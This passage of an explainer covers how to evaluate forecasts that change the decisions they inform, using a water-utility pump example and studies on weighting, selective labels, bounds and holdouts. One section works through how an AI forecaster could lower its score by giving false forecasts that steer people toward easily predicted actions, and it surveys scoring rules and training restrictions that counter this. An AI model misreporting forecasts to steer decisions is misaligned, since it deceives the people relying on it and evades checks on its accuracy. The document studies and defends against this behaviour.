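Boyer and colleagues show that weighting with a poor model of the propensities can produce a larger error than ignoring treatment. In one of their simulations, ignoring treatment gave a Brier score 2.1% too low, while weights from a badly specified model gave one 4.7% too high. The doubly robust estimator, which also uses a model of the outcome, was off by 0.2%.

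They also used ten years of records on 4,149 Americans to test how well two models predicted the risk of heart attack and stroke without statins. One was an ordinary model that ignored who started taking statins, and the other used weights to estimate the risk without them.

| Method | Brier score, ordinary model | Brier score, no-statin model | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, no-statin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
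| Ignore statins | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Outcome model only | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weights only | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

*Lower is better for the Brier score, higher for the AUC.*

When the evaluator ignores statins, the ordinary model appears slightly better. All three corrections reverse the ranking, two of them by a small margin. (The corrected AUCs are higher than the uncorrected ones in the paper's table, although its text describes them as lower.) The three corrections estimate the same quantity, so they should roughly agree, but they differ by two to three standard errors. Boyer and colleagues take this as a sign that at least one of the underlying models is wrong. An evaluator can run this check on any set of records, but agreement would not rule out a hidden cause, because all three methods assume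 there is none.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

A strict threshold makes weighting impossible, but it allows a *regression-discontinuity design*, which compares cases just below the threshold with cases just above it. Suppose another utility has pumps with forecasts of every value and repairs all those above 50%. Pumps at 49% and 51% are nearly alike, but crews repair only those at 51%. If 49% of the pumps at 49% fail and 10% of those at 51% do, the forecast was right just below the threshold, and repairs near the threshold prevent about 40 failures per 100 pumps.

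The design assumes only that the pumps' underlying risk changes smoothly across the threshold. An unrecorded rattle does not bias the comparison if it is about as common on both sides. The assumption fails if engineers who want a repair can adjust a reading to move a pump across the threshold.

The comparison is little help in checking forecasts for pumps far from the threshold, since a forecast of 90% could be badly wrong without changing the result. The original utility could not use this design, because none of its pumps has a forecast between 10% and 60%.

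Hospitals often update their models and thresholds, which complicates the comparison. A patient's score then depends partly on what happened to earlier patients, and the same score can mean different things in different months. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalculating each patient's score under the models and thresholds used for other patients. It then compares patients with similar sets of scores, only some of whom received the intervention because they arrived at different times.

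They simulated a heart disease prevention programme with room for 30% of patients. The risk threshold for referral began at 10% and settled near 18%. At the final threshold, referral raised the chance of attending a preventive visit by 24.7 percentage points, and the method estimated 24.0, give or take about 5. They tested the method only in simulations, and it assumes that the mix of patients stays the same over time. They also used attendance as the outcome, which is known within months, whereas the model forecast heart disease over ten years. Checking that forecast the same way would take much longer.

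### Decision makers who differ in leniency

A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. This is the *selective labels problem*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes it to the data coming from the decision system that the AI is supposed to improve.

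*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example of the resulting selection bias. The decision maker accepts only one kind of case, and they all turn out the same way. The model that best fits those records is then the most extreme one allowed, whatever would have happened to the rejected cases.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced *contraction*, a method that uses differences in leniency between decision makers. It works best when cases reach them more or less at random, as in many courts.

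Suppose two engineers each receive 500 pumps at random, 100 of them high-risk, and neither sees the forecasts. The lenient engineer repairs 50 pumps, 40 high-risk and 10 low-risk. The strict engineer repairs 100, 60 high-risk and 40 low-risk. To keep the numbers simple, assume that within each risk group they choose in effect at random. The evaluator then takes four steps:

1. Take the 450 pumps that the lenient engineer left alone. The outcome of every one is known, and 75 failed.
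2. Remove the 50 with the highest forecasts, as if the AI had sent crews to them. This brings the number of repairs to 100, the same as the strict engineer's.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 400. Ten are high-risk and 390 low-risk, so about 6 + 39 = 45 fail.
4. Compare this with the 400 pumps that the strict engineer left alone, of which 24 + 36 = 60 failed.

With the same number of repairs, the AI's choices leave 15 fewer failures among the unrepaired pumps. The comparison would be fair even if the engineers had listened for rattles that nobody recorded, because each engineer's pumps were a random half of the fleet.

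Contraction does not check the 50 pumps that the lenient engineer repaired. The AI never had the chance to leave any of them unrepaired, so the result describes the engineer and the AI together. If the AI had chosen by itself, it would have repaired all 100 high-risk pumps, and only 40 of the remaining 400 would have failed. If the lenient engineer had instead repaired rattling pumps that the AI would have missed, contraction would make the AI look better than it is.

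Contraction also cannot test a policy of repairing fewer than 50 pumps, and its precision depends on how many cases the most lenient person handled. Above all, it tests only how well the forecasts rank pumps for repair, so it cannot show whether the 60% is accurate.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and describes another way to deal with the missing cases. If several decision makers consistently reject a case, the evaluator assumes it would have turned out badly. In the pump example, the evaluator would count every pump that all the engineers repair as a failure, even though only 60% of those pumps might have failed without the repair.

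In the best-known study to use differences between judges, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) simulated what would happen if an algorithm decided whom to release on bail. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. These estimates of what better decisions could achieve do not show that any particular risk figure was accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as racial inequity or violent crime in particular.

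Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang later studied pretrial decisions in one US city. A small fraction of the judges outperformed the algorithm, but most did not, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some judges may therefore make good use of information the algorithm lacks, which is a reason to distrust weights estimated from court records alone.

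Some studies also use differences between judges to estimate the effect of the decision itself. They usually assume that a judge who is stricter overall is also stricter, at least on average, with each kind of person. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which this is false. Two judges each hear the cases of 600 negligent and 400 diligent people. The first finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the diligent liable, while the second finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the diligent liable. The first judge is stricter overall, with 590 findings of liability against 510, but far more lenient with the diligent.

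Suppose that being found liable raises a diligent person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20% and has no effect on anyone else. The stricter judge's group will then have 16 fewer cases of later negligence, because 160 fewer diligent people were found liable. A researcher who divides 16 fewer cases by 80 extra findings will conclude that each finding lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, although findings never lower it.

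### Bounds

If the utility repairs all 200 high-risk pumps, anywhere from none to all of them might have failed without a repair. The 80 failures among the low-risk pumps are known, so between 80 and 280 of the 1,000 pumps (8% to 28%) would have failed if nobody had repaired any. Further assumptions can narrow this range.

| Assumption about the 200 repaired pumps | Their no-action failure rate | Rate for the whole fleet |
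|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 8–28% |
| Repairs never cause a failure | 10–100% | 10–28% |
| Rate is within 15 points of the 60% seen in older records | 45–75% | 17–23% |

The second row uses the 20 pumps that failed despite a repair. If repairs never cause failures, those pumps would have failed anyway. The third row assumes that, before they had the AI, engineers left many similar pumps alone and 60% of them failed. The 15-point limit allows for ageing and unrecorded differences. It is a judgement, but others can dispute it because it is written down.

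A wide range can still be enough to choose between two forecasters. On no-action outcomes, the AI's 60% forecast has a better Brier score than the rival's 15% whenever the true rate is above 37.5%, the midpoint between the two. With no assumptions, either could score better. In the third row, the AI scores better across the whole range, and still would unless the rate had fallen by more than 22.5 points since the older records.

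*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for cases where some outcomes are known. Among cases that look alike in the records, the evaluator sets a limit on how much the average outcome could differ between those with known outcomes and those with unknown outcomes. The method then gives the best and worst scores the forecaster could have within that limit. The evaluator can also find the "breakdown" level, the difference at which the conclusion no longer holds, and ask whether a difference that large is plausible.

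For example, when the engineers favoured rattling pumps, 10 of the 20 they left alone failed. With no assumptions about the other 180, the no-action rate for the group of 200 could be anything from 5% to 95%. If the rate for the 180 is within 20 points of the 50% seen in the 20, the range narrows to 32–68%, which includes the true 60%. The rival could win only if the repaired pumps were at least 14 points safer than those left alone. This is unlikely, since engineers tend to repair the pumps that worry them. (Chance adds further uncertainty. With only 20 pumps, the 50% itself has a margin of error of about 22 points.)

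Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear. They set limits on differences in outcomes because the reasons behind past decisions can be hard to judge. A loan's outcome is known only if the bank offered the loan and the applicant accepted it, and a researcher may understand the bank's decision much better than the applicant's.

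They also show that contraction's estimate of an algorithm's failure rate is one point within the range of values that the data allow. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing algorithms with human decision makers. If judges see information that the records lack, the data give only a range, and getting a single answer requires the same assumptions as using estimated propensities.

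### Whether records can replace a random holdout

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) argue that records usually can't replace deliberately withholding some forecasts. They consider medical risk scores that hospitals update from time to time, and they want to estimate a patient's risk when doctors have no score, which corresponds to the no-answer world. They propose withholding the score for a random group of patients just large enough to train an accurate update.

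Their first argument is that outcomes influenced by a score do not reveal what the risk would have been without it. Suppose the utility knows only that 15% of the high-risk pumps failed after engineers saw the forecasts. Without the forecasts, the rate might have been 40%, if the forecasts prompted many extra repairs, or still 15%, if the engineers would have repaired nearly all of these pumps anyway. The records fit both explanations equally well. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can remain even if the evaluator knows exactly how the benefit of a score depends on its accuracy.

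They also reject using patients who received a score but no treatment to represent ordinary care. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Without the score, doctors would still prescribe aspirin to some women, so untreated women do not represent ordinary care. Similarly, the 20 pumps left alone by a random draw show the no-action failure rate of 60%, not the no-answer rate of 40%. When doctors or engineers choose whom or what to leave untreated, results in that group may match neither the no-action rate nor the no-answer rate.

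The obvious reply is that many organisations do record what they did. An evaluator could then combine the failure rate after each action with how often people would take that action without the forecast:

P(failure, no forecast) = Σ P(failure | action) × P(action | no forecast).

For the high-risk pumps, this gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40, the correct no-answer rate, without hiding any forecasts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this approach and suggest that a survey of clinicians could supply the last term, but they conclude that the approach is generally impractical, mainly because of hidden information.

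Suppose that without forecasts, the engineers would repair only the 80 pumps that rattle. The 120 quiet pumps would then fail at a rate of 40% and the repaired ones at 10%, so the true no-answer rate is 28%. But in the records made with forecasts, 50% of the 20 unrepaired pumps failed, because four of them rattled. If the log doesn't record which pumps rattled, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%. If it does, the evaluator can apply the formula separately to rattling and quiet pumps and get 28%.

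Recorded interventions can therefore be enough, but only under four conditions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.
- For every kind of case, the records include some examples of each action that people would take without the forecast.
- The forecast affects outcomes only through the recorded actions.
- The evaluator knows what people would do without the forecast, for example from a survey or from recent records made before launch.

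Someone who wants only the no-action outcome doesn't need the last condition, which is one reason Keogh and van Geloven could work from existing records. Their data also included detailed, repeated measurements of each patient's health, which made the first condition more plausible than it would be in a courtroom, where judges see and hear much that nobody writes down.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do accept one kind of natural holdout, the patients of doctors who choose not to use the score. Both the patients and the care they receive have to be typical, which may not be true if the doctors who ignore the score are the most experienced or work in clinics with healthier patients. If the utility can withhold even a few dozen forecasts at random, it can use them to test an estimate from its records. A large disagreement between the two would show that at least one of the four conditions had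 failed.

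## Keeping the forecaster from gaining by steering the decision

People often use accuracy scores to set a consultant's fee, adjust a neural network, or choose which of two AI systems the water utility keeps. The forecaster can then gain by steering people toward actions whose outcomes are easier to forecast. An AI can come to do this without planning to, because training keeps changes that improve the score, including those that improve it by altering what people do. A utility that always keeps the better-scoring system selects for the same behavior, but more slowly.

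### A false forecast that nobody tests

Boeken and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision maker must choose between action 0, which succeeds 50% of the time, and action 1, which succeeds 25% of the time. She asks for a forecast of each and takes the action with the higher forecast.

If the forecaster reports the true chances, she takes action 0, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for action 0 and 25% for action 1, she takes action 1, and the expected loss is

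0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

The false report scores better, and it halves her chance of success. Since she never takes action 0, no outcome can contradict the 20%.

A proper scoring rule does not stop a forecaster from gaining by steering the decision. Even a perfect forecast of an event with probability *q* has an expected Brier loss of *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at 50%, so the forecaster can lower its expected loss by steering towards a decision that puts *q* closer to 0 or 1. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) traces the problem to the decision maker making only one decision, and so seeing an outcome for only one of the forecasts.

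An AI could abuse the pump forecasts in the same way. Suppose repairs are expensive, and the utility repairs a pump only if the forecast reduction in risk is more than 60 percentage points. Repairing a high-risk pump really cuts its risk by 50 points, so an accurate forecast leads to no repairs and an expected loss of 0.24 per pump. If the AI instead forecasts 75% without a repair and 10% with one, crews repair all 200 pumps, the 10% forecast is accurate, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. The utility has paid for 200 repairs it would not have chosen given an accurate forecast, and it has no unrepaired pumps to check the 75% against.

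Markets can have this weakness too. In a *decision market*, which Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each possible action, and the decision maker acts on the final forecasts. Hanson suggested cancelling all bets on the actions not taken. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders can then distort the forecasts for those actions without losing money.

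Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The forecast before the last expert's gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind and the expert will earn nothing, because only the solar forecast improved. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company will still choose solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

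### Why choosing at random is not enough

Boeken and colleagues prove that a scoring rule that uses only the outcome and the forecast for the action taken cannot guarantee honest forecasts if there is no limit on how people might respond to them. The result holds even if the forecast affects only the choice of action, and even if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

The theorem applies to any score that can rate a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy-to-predict event above a perfect forecast of a hard-to-predict one. The Brier score does this. A forecast of 40% for an event with a 25% chance has an expected loss of 0.21, while a perfect forecast of a coin toss has an expected loss of 0.25. For any such score, some way of responding to forecasts makes a false report more rewarding than a true one.

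In one of their examples, the decision maker takes action 1 only if the forecast for action 1 is at least 40% and the forecast for action 0 is at most 40%. Honest forecasts lead to action 0 and give the forecaster a loss of 0.25. Reporting 40% for both leads to action 1 and a loss of 0.21, so this time even the forecast that gets tested is false. If the decision maker instead tosses a coin in a third of cases and follows the rule in the rest, the false report still has a lower loss, about 0.22 against 0.24 for honest forecasts.

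### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

Chen, Kash and colleagues solve the problem by using the probability of the action in the score as well. The decision maker gives every action some chance, draws one, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance that action had. If action *a* has probability π(*a*) and its forecast has an expected loss of *L*(*a*), the expected total is

Σ π(*a*) × *L*(*a*)/π(*a*) = Σ *L*(*a*).

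The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster cannot gain by changing them. In the first example, the results are:

| Report for actions 0 and 1 | Expected loss on action 0 | Expected loss on action 1 | Total after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (true) | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 |
| 20% and 25% (false) | 0.34 | 0.1875 | 0.5275 |

An honest forecast now scores better than the false one by 0.09, the squared error in the false forecast, (0.5 − 0.2)². Inverse-propensity weighting uses the same division to correct records, but here it also removes the forecaster's reason to misreport.

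Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the chosen question's mark by its chance of being chosen. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

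They also prove that a decision market needs positivity, which they call *full support*, whatever the forecasts are. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so no scoring rule can make honesty the single best choice for each. With only one expert, a rule can do without full support for some forecasts, but such forecasts are rare.

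Forecasters do not need to know in advance how likely each action is to be chosen. They only need to trust that every action has some chance, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. The decision maker can therefore look at the final forecasts before setting the probabilities, and give her preferred action a probability as close to 100% as she likes.

Even so, she will sometimes have to take an action that the forecasts advise against. If she does this very rarely, the scores vary widely. Suppose she gives the action with the higher forecast a 99% chance and the other 1%, so that the score for the unlikely action is multiplied by 100. The false report then has the lower expected loss whenever she takes the likely action (0.19 against 0.25), and the higher one only when she takes the unlikely action (34 against about 19). Over 50 decisions, there is a 60% chance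 that she never takes the unlikely action, in which case the false report would usually score better. The guarantee therefore applies to forecasters who care about their long-run average score. A consultant on a one-year contract might reasonably risk a false report.

The decision maker also has to take the unlikely action when the draw selects it. If forecasters expect her to overrule the draw, they have no reason to be honest about that action.

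### Methods that avoid a random choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers a firm that can't or won't make such a commitment and always does what looks best. It proposes rewarding the expert by letting them buy shares of the firm's return. Suppose a success is worth $1, and the price rises steadily from $0 to $1 as the expert buys up to one full share. An expert who expects a 50% chance of success will buy half a share, for an expected profit of $0.125. Steering the firm to the action with a 25% chance would reduce this to about $0.03. The expert therefore wants the firm to take the best action, and the size of the purchase shows how well the expert expects that action to turn out.

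The firm learns little else from the expert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that never encourages bad advice can strictly reward honesty about the expected return of the recommended action, but not about other details, such as how variable the return is. An extra reward for forecasting such details would favour actions with predictable results, including actions that are certain to fail. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a pump failure, the firm can work out the probability from the expected return. But if the expert recommends a repair, this is the probability of failure after a repair, and the 60% no-action forecast remains unchecked. With several experts, the firm must also forbid them to bet against its shares, because such bets would let them profit from its failure.

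Boeken and colleagues consider a simpler version in which the forecaster's score is the decision maker's return. The forecaster then has no reason to steer her toward a worse action, but it has no reason to be precise either. In the first example, reporting 90% for action 0 leads to the same choice as reporting 50%, so it earns the same score. They fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy on the action taken, which must be smaller than the smallest difference in expected return between any two actions. The decision maker therefore has to know a lower limit for that difference in advance, and the forecast for the other action is again untested.

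The usual rules also assume that forecasters care only about their scores. A repair firm that forecasts pump failures would also care about the decision. In 2012, Boutilier proposed *compensation rules*, which make up for what an expert loses when an honest forecast leads to an unwelcome decision. These rules require detailed knowledge of the expert's interests. As Chen, Kash and colleagues note, his model also assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast, so it does not apply to pump repairs.

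Another approach is to remove the advantage of easy events from the score. That advantage comes entirely from the *q*(1 − *q*) in the expected Brier loss. Boeken and colleagues therefore score only the rest, the squared error in the forecast, which they call the *divergence* between the forecast and the outcomes. If *n* cases received the same action and the same forecast *f*, and the event happened in a fraction *r* of them, an unbiased estimate is

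(*r* − *f*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance differences between *r* and the true rate, which occur even when the forecast is perfect. Of the 20 unrepaired high-risk pumps, 12 fail, so the estimate is −0.013 for the AI's 60% forecast and 0.190 for the rival's 15%. An estimate can be negative because an accurate forecaster's estimates average zero over many draws. With several actions, the evaluator averages the estimates, weighting each by its number of cases.

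This method works even when nobody recorded the probability of each action, but it needs at least two comparable cases for every action taken, so it cannot score a single decision. It also removes the reward for steering without penalising it. In the first example, the false report has an expected divergence of zero, just like the true one, because its 25% for action 1 is correct. A forecaster with any other reason to prefer action 1 could still misreport without getting a worse score. The false report would score worse only if every action had some chance of being taken.

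A *proxy forecast* avoids the problem by predicting something that people can observe no matter what they decide. Suppose inspectors check every high-risk pump for a cracked bearing before anyone reads the forecast. If the AI forecasts the inspection result, the ordinary Brier score works because the forecast can't influence that result. If 75% of the pumps have a crack, and older records show that 75% of cracked pumps and 15% of sound ones fail without a repair, the implied no-action failure rate is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 60%. This estimate depends on the link between cracks and failures staying the same. If better lubrication has since cut the failure rate of cracked pumps to 55%, the true figure is 45%, and the AI could forecast every crack perfectly without revealing the change.

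The decision maker can also make forecasters compete. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that using several forecasters can overcome the impossibility that Othman and Sandholm found for one. In a *zero-sum* contest, one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. For instance, each of two forecasters could receive its own score minus its rival's. An event that is easy to predict then helps neither, because it improves both scores equally.

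Suppose that in the first example the decision maker takes whichever action has the highest forecast from either of two forecasters. If both falsely report 20% for action 0 and 25% for action 1, she takes action 1 and their scores cancel. But either forecaster could do better by honestly reporting 50% for action 0. She would then take action 0, and the honest forecaster's expected loss would be 0.25, compared with 0.34 for its rival. This method doesn't require her to take any action at random.

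This protection is weaker when one forecaster knows more than the other, because the better-informed one can gain by steering the decision towards an action that its rival misjudges. The expert in the solar and wind example gained in the same way from an earlier forecaster's mistake. Two copies of one AI would also give little protection, because they would share the same errors and neither could gain by correcting the other.

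### Whether results may train the forecaster

With all these methods, the forecaster is still trained or rewarded based on what happens after its forecast. Bengio and colleagues would rule this out during training. Under their requirement of *consequence-invariance*, developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor based on the effects of releasing its answers. They instead train it on a fixed set of records. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but it is not rewarded for causing them.

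Their reason is that feedback from released answers would create pressure to steer the world. The harms they worry about would require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the same danger in one answer after another. They argue that very few possible predictors would err in this way, and that training is unlikely to find one unless some signal leads towards it.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. If two futures that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely are swapped, and the past is left unchanged, training should proceed in the same way. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast influences the odds. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer the number to −5 in the same way. It could still steer the number to zero,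 because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. They acknowledge that the requirement is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have yet to work out exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain-language rule.

The ban covers only the current round of training. Developers may add later outcomes to the records for the next round, as ordinary observations. For example, the utility could record that the AI forecast 60%, that a crew repaired the pump, and that the pump survived. A later model could learn from this how repairs affect pumps. But developers may not run several versions of the model and keep the one whose released forecasts came true most often.

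Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, by contrast, keeps learning from new outcomes, but only in cases where its answer is withheld, because an answer nobody reads cannot influence the outcome. It can therefore adapt to changes at the utility between training rounds, whereas a predictor trained on fixed records cannot adapt until the next round.

The disagreement matters most when released answers affect withheld cases. Suppose two AIs each serve half of the utility's depots, and one AI's released forecasts lead managers to replace a mixed collection of pumps with a single, very predictable model. That AI's withheld forecasts will then score better, although it has become no better at forecasting. An oracle that pursues only its score on the current question has no reason to cause this, but, as Wei Dai objected, training may not produce such an oracle. If the utility keeps whichever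 AI has the better withheld scores over several years, it will reward this influence anyway. Bengio and colleagues' rule excludes that kind of selection during training.

Neither approach has strong experimental support. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment was very small. Bengio and colleagues offer proofs that depend on assumptions about training, and they leave the design of a working system to later research. Learning from withheld cases seems a reasonable risk for a pump forecaster that can influence events only through the engineers who read it. A complete ban is easier to justify for a system that can plan around its own tests.

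The utility could also train the AI on fixed records and use the withheld cases only to measure its accuracy. The utility would presumably still replace an AI that scored badly. If it did this many times and always kept the best scorer, the replacements would amount to a slow form of training.

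## How many decisions to leave unmade

The most reliable checks all involve choosing some forecasts at random and preventing people from acting on them or seeing them. If the forecasts are any good, some of those cases will turn out worse than they needed to. An organisation that wants to check its AI's accuracy this way therefore has to decide how much harm to accept and who should bear it.

At the water utility, leaving 20 high-risk pumps unrepaired costs about 10 extra failures a year, because 12 of them fail instead of 2. In return, the utility learns the no-action failure rate with a standard error of 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pumps, so halving it takes 80 pumps and 40 extra failures. (This assumes that crews could have repaired all 200. If they had time for only 180, then 20 pumps would have gone without a repair anyway,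 and drawing lots costs only what the engineers would have gained by choosing well.)

The utility would have left the 800 low-risk pumps alone anyway, so the check caused none of their 80 failures. Those failures give the group's failure rate to within about one percentage point.

Hiding a forecast causes fewer failures than withholding a repair. Hiding a high-risk forecast raises the failure rate from 15% to 40%, which adds an average of 0.25 failures per pump, compared with 0.5 when a repair is withheld. But hiding forecasts can't replace leaving pumps unrepaired as a way to test the 60% figure.

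The number of pumps the utility needs to leave unrepaired depends on how it would use the result. If it only wants to choose between the AI's 60% and the rival's 15%, leaving 10 pumps unrepaired will let it pick the right forecaster about 95% of the time, but will lead to 5 failures. If the rival had said 50%, the utility would need to leave about 160 pumps unrepaired, with 80 failures, to be right 90% of the time. It might reasonably decide not to find out, since it would send crews to the same pumps under either forecast.

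A test that is too small causes harm without answering its question. Gower-Winter and Krempl derived their sample-size formula partly for settings where tests are expensive or ethically doubtful, and an evaluator can do a similar calculation before withholding anything.

### A formula for the best size

For a hospital that withholds a risk score from some patients in order to retrain it, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total expected cost as

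total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

*N* is the number of patients in one cycle between updates, and *n* is the number who go without a score. *k*₁ is the average loss for a patient without a score, such as the chance of falling ill under ordinary care. *k*₂(*n*) is the average loss for a patient whose doctor sees a score trained on *n* patients. The first term grows as the hospital withholds more scores, while the second shrinks because a larger training set makes the score better and fewer patients are left to receive it.

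There are 200 high-risk pumps, so *N* is 200. Without forecasts, 40% of them fail, so *k*₁ is 0.40. Suppose a forecaster trained on *n* sealed pumps leads to a failure rate of 0.15 + 2/*n*, which approaches the earlier 15% as *n* grows.

| Pumps with sealed forecasts | Failures among them | Failure rate with the new forecaster | Failures among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 66.5 | 70.5 |
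| 20 | 8 | 25% | 45 | 53 |
| 40 | 16 | 20% | 32 | 48 |
| 60 | 24 | 18.3% | 25.7 | 49.7 |
| 80 | 32 | 17.5% | 21 | 53 |

The best holdout size is 40 cases. Withholding 20 too few causes 5 extra failures, while withholding 20 too many causes fewer than 2. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give this as a general reason to prefer a holdout that is too large to one that is too small. Each unnecessary withheld case adds at most a fixed amount of harm, but a badly trained forecaster harms everyone who relies on it.

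They prove that a best size exists under four conditions. The number of patients without scores must not affect their care. More training data must make the score more useful, and each additional patient must help less than the one before. Finally, the score must be worse than no score when trained on very little data and better when trained on enough. The first condition fails if doctors learn to imitate the score. The second can also fail, because some models get worse for a while as their training data grows. In a simulation of such a model, the total cost had two low points, and a method that assumed a smooth curve gave a size between them, far from the best one.

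### How the cost grows with the population

The same paper asks whether a holdout is worth having at all. Here the cost of a strategy is the number of bad outcomes beyond those that would occur if doctors knew every patient's risk exactly. The proofs assume that:

- the true risks drift gradually and unpredictably;
- a score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*;
- the harm from an inaccurate score is proportional to its squared error;
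- patients arrive at a steady rate.

If the hospital updates its score at fixed intervals, the best holdout is of order √*N*. A hospital group with four times as many patients should withhold about twice as many scores, or half as large a share. (The pump formula scales the same way, so with 800 high-risk pumps, the best number to seal would be 80.) The harm to patients whose scores are withheld and the harm from limited training data both grow like √*N*. Drift between updates adds further harm proportional to *N*, which no holdout can remove. But for large populations, the total harm comes close to that of an imaginary hospital that could train on unaffected patients without withholding any scores.

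If updates also become more frequent as *N* grows, the total cost can grow as slowly as *N*^(2/3). Eight times as many patients would then mean four times the cost. Without a holdout, the cost grows at least in proportion to *N*, whether the hospital keeps its old score or retrains on outcomes the score has already influenced.

The theorem against other strategies applies only to methods whose error does not vanish as data accumulates, and such an error naturally harms a fixed share of patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that nearly all methods without a holdout have this kind of error, but a utility with a complete log of its repairs might avoid it. The results also describe how harm grows with an organisation's size, and a small organisation may care more about the harm at its present size. If risks do not drift, keeping the old score is better than withholding anything.

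### The pre-eclampsia example

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the formula to their pre-eclampsia score, ASPRE. They imagined a population of five million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so *N* is 400,000. Doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women they judged at highest risk, with or without the score's help. They measured harm by the number of cases of pre-eclampsia.

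An estimation method that assumes a simple curve for *k*₂(*n*) gave a best holdout size of 12,684 women, with a 90% interval of 10,811 to 14,556. A more flexible method gave 13,313. Both are about 3% of pregnancies. In a 2023 draft, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the first figure as 10,271 (8,103 to 12,438). That estimate lies outside the later interval, so these intervals evidently leave out much of the uncertainty about the model's inputs.

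The exact size of the holdout matters little, because the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases is almost the same for all sizes near the best one. The two methods' estimates are 8,177 and 8,164 cases over five years. A woman without a score would have a 2.354% risk of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034% for a woman whose doctor sees the new score. The 12,684 women in the holdout would therefore have about 41 more cases than if they had received the new score. If nobody had a score, the whole population would have about 1,200 more cases than under the plan.

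These figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for guiding a health service. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues took the risks and the accuracy of ordinary care from published studies. They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it to estimate how quickly the score improves. They also assumed that the score needs an update, and did not estimate how many cases would result from keeping the old one.

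### Measuring accuracy and retraining

Retraining a model usually takes more withheld cases than checking its accuracy, because retraining involves estimating how every predictor affects the risk, while a check may need to estimate only one number. Data from twenty pumps can be enough to show that 60% is a better forecast than 15%, but too little to estimate how age, vibration and water quality combine to cause failures.

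Rare events narrow the gap between the sample sizes needed for evaluation and for retraining. Measuring the pre-eclampsia rate in the holdout to within a fifth of its value would take about 4,000 women, a third of the number needed for retraining. Measuring it to within a tenth would take about 16,000, more than the number needed for retraining. An evaluator who wants separate results for different hospitals or ethnic groups needs enough cases in each.

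The two purposes also call for different timing. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would withhold scores late in the five-year cycle, so that the training data is fresh when the new score goes into use. Someone who wants to catch a failing model early has to withhold scores in a few cases continuously. The same cases can serve both purposes if the evaluator scores the old model on them before using them to train the new one. Those cases cannot fairly test the new model, because it has already learned from their outcomes.

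### Who may be asked to go without

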